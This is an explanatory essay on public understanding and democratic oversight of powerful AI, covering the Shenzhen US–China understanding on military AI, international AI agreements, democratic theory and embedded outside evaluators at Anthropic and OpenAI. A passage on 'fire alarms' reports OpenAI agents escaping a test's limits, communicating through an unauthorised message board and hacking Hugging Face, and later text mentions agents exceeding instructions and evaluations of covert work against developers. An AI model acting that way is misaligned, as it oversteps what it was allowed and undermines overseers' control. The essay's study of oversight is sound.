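# Public understanding, critical judgement and democratic oversight of powerful AI

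## What would it mean for the public to oversee powerful AI?

Public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is citizens' control over what governments and companies do with it. Citizens exercise it by voting and through their elected representatives, with help from courts, journalists and campaign groups. Most of this happens within individual countries. Since 2023, governments have also made agreements with one another about powerful AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and any AI whose mistakes could kill many people. They have produced a series of summit declarations, a treaty, a United Nations forum and a channel through which the United States and China are to tell each other about dangerous incidents. Officials negotiate these arrangements, and few citizens follow the meetings.

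Theorists of democracy disagree about whether that matters. Some argue that democratic oversight requires public understanding, because people cannot control a decision they do not understand. Others argue that citizens can manage with very little knowledge as long as parliaments, experts and reporters watch on their behalf and raise the alarm when something goes wrong. A recent agreement illustrates what is at stake between these views.

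### The Shenzhen understanding

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, during the annual Asia-Pacific economic summit. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent described the agreement as one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

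Neither government appears to have published a text that citizens could consult, so the public has only a handful of remarks, which differ. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called on the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. Xinhua presented this as Xi's own position and reported no agreement on military AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told the American network NBC that both leaders favoured some minimum guardrails for AI but had not gone into what the minimum would be. These accounts do not flatly contradict each other, but someone who read only Xinhua would not learn that China had accepted a limit on its armed forces, if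 indeed it had.

Bessent's wording also leaves open which decisions it covers and how much involvement it requires. In one interview, Bessent referred to "any military decisions", then "major military actions", and then launching a "major military operation". A drone that picks out a single vehicle is making a military decision, but few officers would call the strike a major operation. "Involved" is even vaguer. It describes an officer who studies each target before approving it, but arguably also one who approves two hundred targets in ten minutes because the software has ranked them.

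There is also no known way to check whether either country keeps its word. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but the evidence that a person approved a strike is in the records of the armed force that carried it out. Reuters reported that the agreement called for safeguards besides human involvement, but gave no details. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

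No official announced a vote on the Shenzhen understanding either. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, but a president can reach a spoken understanding with a foreign leader without asking Congress. An American who wants a stricter agreement can still press a member of Congress to question Bessent, and vote accordingly at the next election. China holds no competitive national elections, so its citizens can't put the same pressure on their government.

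### Democratic oversight and human oversight

Bessent was describing what engineers and lawyers call human oversight, in which a person watches a particular AI system at work and can step in to correct or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires this kind of oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Democratic oversight, by contrast, is the power of citizens, directly or through representatives, to learn of decisions about AI, judge them, and change them or punish the people responsible, mostly by voting them out.

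A country can easily have human oversight of its weapons without democratic oversight, or the reverse. A military dictatorship could post an officer at every launch console and give its citizens no say over what the officer may approve. Conversely, a parliament could debate missile defence in public and then vote to let the interceptors fire on their own, because incoming missiles leave no time for a person to decide. Citizens would then have democratic oversight of a weapon that no human oversees at the moment of firing. Promising to keep "humans in charge" of military AI is therefore not the same as promising the public any control over it.

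Each part of democratic oversight can also fail on its own. In the Shenzhen case, Americans learned of a decision through a television interview, but they can hardly judge it while its terms are unknown. Although they can still punish the people who made it, voters who cannot tell whether the agreement is strict or empty have little basis for doing so.

### Four kinds of knowledge, and resilience

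Public understanding covers what people have heard of, know and can explain about AI and the rules made for it. The least demanding part is awareness. Someone who saw a headline about Trump, Xi and military AI is aware of the Shenzhen understanding, but may wrongly believe that the presidents signed a treaty. That person lacks factual knowledge of who agreed to what, when, and how binding it is. A pollster who asks only whether people have heard of an agreement will count this person as informed.

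AI literacy is the knowledge and skills that people need to use, question and judge AI systems. Civic competence is knowing who makes decisions, how to influence them, and how to judge whether they did what they promised. Schools and employers tend to teach these separately, if they teach civic competence at all, and people often have one without the other. An engineer who builds image-recognition software may be able to explain why a system that did well in tests could misread a vehicle in fog. But to object to the American position on military AI, the engineer might write to the Pentagon or the State Department, unaware that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the official AI talks with China planned for mid-September 2026 (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). They were the first such talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. A retired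 parliamentary clerk might be unable to say what a neural network is, yet find out within an hour which committee could summon Bessent.

People disagree about how much of each skill a citizen needs. The engineer's skill bears on whether human involvement in a fast-moving strike has any practical effect, and the clerk's on whether anyone will have to answer for the strike. A public with only one of these types would leave some of the oversight undone, but one with a few of each, who talk to each other and to reporters, might do reasonably well.

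All these kinds of knowledge are less useful if people lose their judgement under pressure. Intellectual resilience here means the ability to keep forming sound judgements under persuasion, falsehood, uncertainty and reliance on machines. It is not an established technical term, and researchers have no agreed test for it. It overlaps with two better-established ideas, epistemic security and epistemic autonomy. A society has epistemic security when its means of producing, sharing and checking reliable information hold up against attack and decay. A person has epistemic autonomy when they form and revise beliefs by their own reasoning and do not simply adopt someone else's.

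Intellectual resilience, which differs from both, is the ability to know when to rely on others and to notice when a source no longer deserves trust. Someone who rejects every expert and every newspaper may keep their autonomy, in a crude sense, while their judgement gets steadily worse. Even a careful reader will go wrong if every available record is false, so individual resilience depends partly on epistemic security. It would be unfair to blame citizens for misjudging an agreement when governments have given them conflicting accounts or none.

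### Elites, opinions and legitimacy

Elites here are people in leading positions in government, business, research, media or civil society who shape decisions, such as ministers, treaty negotiators, and the heads of AI companies and large campaign groups. The elite–public gap is a difference between them and the general public in knowledge, preferences or confidence in institutions. Negotiators normally know more than the public because they work on the subject all day. It is more troubling for democratic oversight when their preferences differ from the public's, because they may be agreeing to things that voters would reject.

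Officials may not know that such a gap exists. A minister who assumes that voters do not care about military AI holds a second-order belief (a belief about what other people believe), which may be wrong. Finding out what the public wants is also difficult, because people will often answer a survey question about an issue they have never thought about. Researchers therefore distinguish these quick answers from considered opinions, which people hold after receiving balanced information and having time to discuss it. One way to obtain considered opinions is a mini-public, a randomly selected group of citizens who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgement.

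All this bears on legitimacy, a word with two easily confused meanings. A body has normative legitimacy if it has the right to make rules, judged by moral or democratic standards. It has sociological legitimacy if people believe it has that right. Suppose a survey found that nine in ten Americans were happy to let the two presidents settle the matter of military AI between themselves. The Shenzhen understanding would then have considerable sociological legitimacy in the United States. A critic could still object that no legislature had approved it and that nobody outside the two delegations knew its terms, and public support would not refute that objection. A treaty may also pass through every proper stage and still lack sociological legitimacy because the public has never heard of it. Surveys can measure sociological legitimacy, but normative legitimacy has to be established by argument,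 and political theorists disagree about which argument is right.

### What governments have agreed

An international AI norm is a shared standard for AI conduct among states, and it can be anything from a spoken understanding to a binding treaty. A state that breaks a binding rule breaks international law. Ignoring a voluntary declaration is not illegal, though the state may lose some trust or reputation. As the table shows, how binding an agreement is is separate from how much of it the public can see.

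| Agreement | Legal force | What the public can see | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, Bletchley (2023) to New Delhi (2026) | Voluntary | Full texts | Four summits held |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Full text, signatures, parliamentary votes | 21 signatories by June 2026; EU ratified in May 2026 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Advice and discussion only | Reports, written contributions, session transcripts | First Dialogue held in July 2026 |
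| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Political commitment | A White House fact sheet and a one-page Chinese statement | Announced in September 2026; "incident" undefined |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Spoken | Remarks by officials | Announced in November 2026; workings unexplained |

The AI summit series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable AI systems could do serious harm and promised to cooperate on studying the risks. The United States and China both took part. Summits in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 produced further declarations. Anyone can read the texts, but citizens can enforce little in them. No outside body checks whether governments act on them, and governments face no legal penalty for declining to sign, as the United States and the United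 Kingdom did in Paris.

The United Nations has gone furthest in opening its discussions of AI to others. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report each year on AI research findings, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. According to the *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), its four themes were safe and trustworthy AI, AI's opportunities, the divide between countries that have AI and those that do not, and human rights. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, wrote the sheet to brief delegations. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can bind anyone. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, nevertheless judged that the UN forum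 was advancing, and observed that corporate leaders now took part in such meetings.

Citizens can access all the material from this process, but hardly anyone could get through it without a journalist or a campaign group to pick out what matters. The organisers received about 1,600 written contributions, according to the opening speech in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, though speech-recognition software garbled the figure in the transcript. The session in the United Nations' *Safe, secure and trustworthy AI* ran for nearly three hours, and the UN warns that these automatic transcripts are not official records.

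The one binding instrument is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and its parties undertake to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Members of the European Parliament consented to it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The vote is on public record, so a voter in any EU country could ask their own members how they voted. The Union then ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

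The EU's ratification does not by itself bring the convention into force. That takes five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and then a three-month wait (Kris Yotam's wiki, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). In June 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed the date of the EU's ratification but no date of entry into force. People who look the treaty up may get the wrong impression of how many parties have signed it. AlgeriaTech's *Why This Treaty Is Different from Everything Before It* reports more than 50 signatories in addition to the 27 EU member states, but the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 in all after Albania signed on 15 June. The convention also excludes national defence, so even when it is in force, the most binding and best documented of these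 agreements will not cover the subject that Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen.

The US–China incident channel came out of Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. People following the news that week had reason to expect nothing new on AI, because on 24 September Trump said that it would be a big topic with Xi but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Late the following night, the administration released a fact sheet with two commitments on AI (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026). The countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of super intelligence, with the next exchange due by November, and open a channel for communicating about incidents.

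Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. This gap matters because a model that escapes its developer's control, a cyberattack by criminals using AI and a military system that fires by mistake would require different messages to different people. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, set a limit on the arrangement, writing in remarks quoted by Stan that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

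China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the channel in a one-page statement that gave few details, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The September commitments are firmer than the Shenzhen understanding because both governments put them in writing. But even the vocabulary is unsettled. The White House announced in September that both countries would now say "super intelligence", yet in November Xinhua's English report had Xi speaking of artificial intelligence and only Trump of super intelligence.

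The two governments' accounts also differ in this way on subjects other than AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the White House listed rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need, among its concerns after the presidents' summit in Beijing in May 2026, but Chinese officials did not name them in their main statement.

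## How much do citizens need to know to hold decision-makers to account?

An American who heard Scott Bessent describe the Shenzhen understanding on television learned that it exists and little else. Can that person hold anyone to account for it? People who answer no usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Citizens oversee decision-makers only if they can impose sanctions on them, for example by voting them out.
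2. Sanctions control decision-makers only if they depend on a judgement of what those people did.
3. A judgement of what they did is sound only if it rests on understanding.
4. So democratic oversight requires a public that understands the decisions.

The conclusion goes further than the premises. They imply only that the judgement must draw on understanding at some point. They don't settle how much understanding is enough, or whether a few people could have it on everyone else's behalf. The premises also need some qualification.

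### Sanctions and judgements

Voters rarely have to use a sanction for it to work. The political scientist Carl Friedrich pointed out in the 1930s that officials anticipate reactions, so a minister who expects an outcry over a plan will often drop it before the public hears of it. Voters can also elect decent people who share their aims and will serve them even when nobody is watching. James Fearon argued in 1999 that much of voting is selection of this kind. But ministers fear an outcry only because outcries sometimes force ministers out of office, and voters who choose badly need a way to undo the choice. The first premise therefore holds, as long as "can impose" means that the threat of a sanction is credible.

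The threat is less direct for AI companies because the public can't vote out a chief executive. People have to work through legislators, regulators and courts, or take their business elsewhere.

Ministers' electoral incentive to handle AI well depends on how much doing so improves their chance of staying in office. Suppose voters remove 60% of the ministers who handle AI badly and 40% of those who handle it well. These voters misjudge 40% of ministers, but handling AI well still raises a minister's chance of staying in office from 40% to 60%. If they removed half of each group, ministers would have no electoral reason to handle AI well. Voters therefore need to judge ministers better than chance, which is much easier than judging them all correctly.

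Voters can do better than chance by looking at results. John Ferejohn showed in a 1986 model of elections that voters can discipline a politician whose actions they never see by re-electing the politician only if their own welfare reaches a certain level. For example, drivers who know nothing about asphalt can judge a roads minister by the potholes. This method works badly for rare disasters. If careless rules lead to a catastrophe in one year out of a hundred, about 96% of four-year terms will pass without one, and voters who look only at results will reward careless and careful ministers alike. With powerful AI, somebody has to examine the precautions before anything goes wrong, which takes understanding.

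### The evidence against the voter

Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who had written propaganda in the First World War, doubted that citizens could know enough to hold decision-makers to account. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he argued that people act on pictures of the world in their heads, most of which they get second hand. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), a bleaker book, he wrote that he had never met anyone who lived up to the civics textbook ideal of a citizen informed about everything, and admitted that he lacked the time to do so himself. He thought the public could only step in during a crisis and back one group of insiders against another, going by rough signs such as which side refused to face an open inquiry.

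Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian-born economist, based his definition of democracy on similar doubts. *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) defines democracy as a method of choosing leaders by letting them compete for votes. Schumpeter thought that people reason worse about politics than about their own business because they don't directly bear the consequences of their political decisions. He also thought that they should leave elected leaders alone between elections, which would mean not writing to Congress about military AI.

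Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) why sensible people might choose to know little about politics. Suppose the better candidate's AI policy is worth $10,000 to a voter, and a single vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Studying the candidates then has an expected return of a tenth of a cent, before subtracting the value of the time it takes. Economists call the result rational ignorance. It is a good explanation of why people don't read treaties, but by the same calculation hardly anyone should vote, and yet many people do. People evidently follow politics for other reasons too, such as duty, enjoyment or anger.

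Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers four years apart resembled each other about as closely as their answers two years apart, which would not have happened if people had been slowly changing their minds. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the pattern fitted a small group with firm opinions and a large remainder who answered as if at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions produce some of this instability, because a person with a steady view can reasonably answer an ambiguous question differently on different days. Both explanations give reason to doubt polls that ask about an "AI treaty" without describing one.

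For *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* (1996), Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter gathered some two thousand factual questions that pollsters had asked over about half a century. Only about four in ten of the questions got correct answers from more than half of respondents. Richer, older and better-educated people did best, and people who knew more held steadier opinions and voted more consistently with them. This inequality matters more here than the average, because if officials respond to the people who can follow what they do, they will respond to a well-off minority.

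Ignorance might still be harmless if people's mistakes cancelled out, but Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that they do not. He compared about 1,500 members of the American public with 250 economists and found that, on many questions, the public's answers leaned to one side of the economists'. For instance, non-economists were far more likely to blame economic trouble on foreign aid, which is a tiny part of the federal budget. The gap remained when Caplan adjusted for the economists' higher incomes, secure jobs and political views. The comparison assumes that the economists were right, which is easier to accept for the size of the aid budget than for questions on which economists have since changed their minds. No group of AI specialists agrees enough about AI risk to serve as the benchmark for a similar test.

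In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels dispute the idea that voters can at least judge results. They reported that President Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in New Jersey's beach counties in 1916, after a series of shark attacks that summer. They also estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too wet or too dry. But when Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall studied other fatal shark attacks and reanalysed the New Jersey votes in different ways, they found little evidence that shark attacks affect elections. There is more support for Achen and Bartels's broader claim that most voters side with a party because of the groups they belong to, and adopt many of its positions afterwards.

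In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan drew the most radical conclusion by defending experiments with epistocracy, or rule by those who know. Brennan argued that people have a right to competent government, much as a defendant has a right to jurors who listen to the evidence, and that an ignorant electorate violates that right. Under epistocracy, a country might give extra votes to people who pass a test, or it might let everyone vote, quiz them at the same time, and estimate statistically how the public would have voted if everyone had scored full marks.

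Giving extra votes to more knowledgeable citizens could go wrong with AI, because it would give the industry extra votes on its own regulation. Many of the people who would score best on a test about the most capable models build those models for a living, and some own shares in the companies.

### What the defenders of democracy reply

John Dewey answered Lippmann within two years in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but thought that experts cut off from ordinary people would lose touch with the problems they were supposed to solve. He compared the public to the wearer of a shoe, who knows where it hurts even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Similarly, a patient whose insurer has used AI to refuse a claim knows something that the system's designers may not. Dewey's point applies less well to harms that nobody has felt yet, which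 are the subject of most international agreements on powerful AI.

Hélène Landemore argued in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a large and varied group can outperform a small and clever one. Landemore drew on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page about problem-solvers who each search for a better answer until they get stuck. The best individuals tend to get stuck in the same places because they search in similar ways, whereas members of a mixed group get stuck in different places and can help one another along. The result assumes that whenever the group is stuck short of the best answer, at least one member can improve on it, and that everyone recognises an improvement on seeing it. These are demanding assumptions, and the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that once they are in place, diversity itself contributes little to the result. Landemore's argument also applies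 better to people who talk to each other, such as members of a citizens' assembly, than to millions of people voting separately.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund responds to epistocracy by arguing that knowing more does not give anyone the right to rule. People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, so nobody can justify expert rule to everyone who would have to live under it. Educated voters might also share an unnoticed bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good. But Estlund still thinks ignorance can do harm, because democracy's authority depends partly on its tendency to make better decisions than a coin toss, which would also be fair.

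### Can a crowd know more than its members?

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that a group can be right more often than its members, even if each member does only slightly better than chance. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If three voters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single voter.

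More voters strengthen the effect. If 1,001 independent voters are each right 51% of the time, an average of about 510.5 will be right, with a standard deviation of about 15.8. A majority is at least 501, a little over half a standard deviation below the average, so the majority is right about 74% of the time. With 10,001 voters, that rises to about 98%. But the effect reverses when voters are right less than half the time. If each of the 1,001 is right only 49% of the time, the majority is right about 26% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further.

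A small group of informed people can make the majority much more likely to be right. Suppose that 20 of the 1,001 know the answer and the other 981 guess at random. The guesses roughly cancel out, leaving the 20 informed votes, and the majority is again right about 74% of the time. Defenders of democracy find this encouraging, but systematic errors of the kind Caplan found could undo it. If the 981 are right 48% of the time instead of 50%, the majority is right only about 27% of the time.

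Real voters do not judge independently either. They watch the same broadcasts, follow the same parties and, increasingly, consult the same few AI models. The table shows what happens when some of the 1,001 voters copy one source while the rest judge for themselves.

| How the 1,001 voters decide | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| All independent, each right 51% of the time | 74% |
| All independent, each right 49% of the time | 26% |
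| 50 copy a source that is right 51% of the time; the rest are independent at 51% | 58% |
| 100 copy that source; the rest are independent at 51% | 51% |
| 100 copy a source that is right 80% of the time; the rest are independent at 51% | 80% |

If just a hundred voters, a tenth of the electorate, copy the same source, they wipe out nearly all the benefit of having many voters. The hundred vote the same way, and the small random differences among the other 901 almost never outweigh them. The majority therefore becomes about as reliable as that source. This can be an improvement, because a source that is right 80% of the time lifts the majority above the 74% it would reach if everyone thought independently.

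The numbers assume that each voter is close to guessing and that the question has a correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether a safety test would catch a dangerous model, but arguably not to how much danger to accept in exchange for faster medical research, and averaging votes cannot create one. But for factual questions about AI, on which most people have little to go on, the theorem is a reason to pay more attention to whom voters copy than to what they know.

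### Borrowing someone else's judgement

*The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), by Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, sets out when people can safely follow someone else's judgement. It argues that a listener will believe a speaker who seems to know the subject and to want the same outcome. If their interests conflict, the listener may still believe a speaker who faces a penalty for lying, risks having the claim checked, or has to spend effort or money to make it. Lupia and McCubbins tested this by having people bet on coin tosses with advice from someone who had seen the coin. The subjects mostly followed advisers who earned money when the bet succeeded, or who faced a large enough penalty for lying, and ignored the others.

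A speaker, even a fraud, can persuade listeners by seeming to know the subject and to have reason to be honest. But the listeners end up better informed only if both impressions are correct.

Lupia had already found voters using this method in an election. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing proposals to reform car insurance, all of them long and technical. Lupia questioned 339 voters as they left the polls in Los Angeles. Those who knew little about the proposals but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like those who had studied the details. Voters who distrusted the industry could still use its position, by voting the other way.

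Shortcuts don't replace knowledge entirely, because people need some knowledge to pick the right one. Bartels estimated in 1996 how Americans in six presidential elections would have voted if fully informed. The average individual's probability of supporting a candidate differed from the fully informed estimate by about ten percentage points, and the overall result by about three, so a good part of the error cancelled out, but not all of it. Richard Lau and David Redlawsk found in mock election campaigns that shortcuts helped people who already knew a lot about politics and could mislead those who did not.

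AI companies easily meet the condition of knowledge, since they know more about their models than anyone else. Their interests overlap with the public's in some ways, because a disaster would be bad for business, but they also gain from moving faster than their competitors and from looking safe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent much of its October 2026 investor presentation on its safety measures, ahead of a planned stock market flotation at a valuation above $2 trillion, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company has a reason to be accurate with investors, who can sue over false statements, but the public has fewer ways to hold it to what it writes in a blog post.

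Officials often know less about the technology, but they know what they agreed to and want credit for it. Bessent called the Shenzhen understanding a major achievement, and a listener could reasonably have discounted that claim. The main check on him was that the other side might give a different account, as Xinhua's report more or less did.

Journalists usually understand the subject less well than the people they write about, but competing journalists can catch their mistakes. Their reporting is most useful to non-experts when it covers something readers can assess without technical knowledge. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Readers can infer from this that the testing is voluntary without knowing how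 it works.

### Waiting for the alarm

Citizens who rely on others still need to know when to pay attention. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. With "police patrols", members inspect a sample of an agency's work for violations. With "fire alarms", Congress gives citizens and interest groups the right to see what agencies are doing, complain and seek a remedy, and members act when someone complains. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress was sensibly leaving the watching to people who cared enough to do it, whereas critics who saw few patrols had concluded that it was neglecting its job.

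Michael Schudson's *The Good Citizen* (1998) compares the "monitorial citizen" to a parent at a swimming pool, who may be chatting or half reading but keeps an eye on the water and can jump in. This demands far less of voters than the ideal Lippmann thought impossible, but gives them a larger role than Schumpeter allowed.

In July 2026, several agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In a letter from the House of Commons (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs its science and technology committee, asked Britain's AI minister whether companies had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She set a deadline of 18 September for a reply and promised to publish both the letter and the reply. Few British voters could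 have explained how the agents escaped, but one of their representatives was asking useful questions about it within weeks of the press reports.

The case was favourable to the theory because the agents had harmed another company, which had every reason to complain. Many of the most important decisions in AI have no such victim. Nobody outside the organisation sees any sign that a developer is letting its models do more and more of its research, or that an officer is approving military targets without looking at them.

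False and repeated alarms are also a problem. John Zaller suggested in 2003 that the news should work like a burglar alarm, sounding only for urgent matters, and Lance Bennett replied that the alarm rings constantly, often over minor ones. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, observed in October that a new case of AI agents exceeding their instructions had come out every week or two since late August. People who hear such reports so often may become more alert or may stop paying attention.

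### Putting watchers inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two AI companies agreed to give outside evaluators access, which could provide a source of warning where there had been none. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September that every leading developer give such evaluators roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic began in October with six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. They have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is doing this because it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. A few people therefore see the evidence and tell everyone else what they conclude, which is a clear example of the reliance on others' judgement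 that Lupia and McCubbins describe.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangements vary a good deal.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | What may not reach the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Material in categories that Anthropic may redact |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Confidential evidence; staff remarks that OpenAI will not confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently |
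| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training by reward | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Confidential information; all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Much of it, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

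These people have the expertise, but they may not see enough to use it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can ask for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish any requests that OpenAI refuses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September.

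On money, the evidence that evaluators want what the public wants is fairly good. Anthropic does not pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, as IT之家 reported, and Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power and workspace. Goodfire is a harder case, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't bought, but Mowshowitz remarked that Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

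Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant this close to a client would have to step aside. Gyges also objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. This last objection seems the most serious. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can ask them to leave, which gives an evaluator who hopes to be invited back a motive to soften its criticism.

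There is some evidence that METR has not been too tactful. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a point that an evaluator anxious to please would probably have left out.

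Lupia and McCubbins's theory relies on checking when interests are in doubt, and checking is the weakest part of the arrangements. According to Сизов, the October terms let Anthropic redact only narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture, and left METR free to comment on whether a redaction was justified. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared three weeks later, was subject to broader redaction terms, according to METR. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

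The study examined how much AI is speeding up its own development, and it raised concern in Parliament. Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full text. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White confirmed that METR had found models improving on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. White also accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the report, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee of elected members.

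Anthropic would find Byrne's argument hard to answer, because it already accepts that outsiders can read its secrets without leaking them, as METR's staff do every day. OpenAI's arrangement has a similar gap. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members voters did not choose.

Even with better access, evaluators would lack settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, as Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. A financial auditor checks accounts against published standards, and a second auditor can repeat the work, whereas an AI evaluator often has to form an overall impression. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If outside researchers can't see that evidence, they can't dispute the interpretation,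 and the methods will be slow to improve. Companies could partly address this by making specific claims that an evaluator can confirm or refute, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes. Apollo also warns that such evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions.

### What citizens cannot delegate

The third premise is therefore true only in an amended form. Somebody must understand the conduct, but it can be a METR employee, a reporter or a clerk to a parliamentary committee. Citizens can leave it to such people to know what reinforcement learning is, but they need to judge whether those people are reliable, and they can't delegate all of that judgement. A voter who relies on METR to assess a model, and on a newspaper to assess METR, still has to decide whether to rely on the newspaper.

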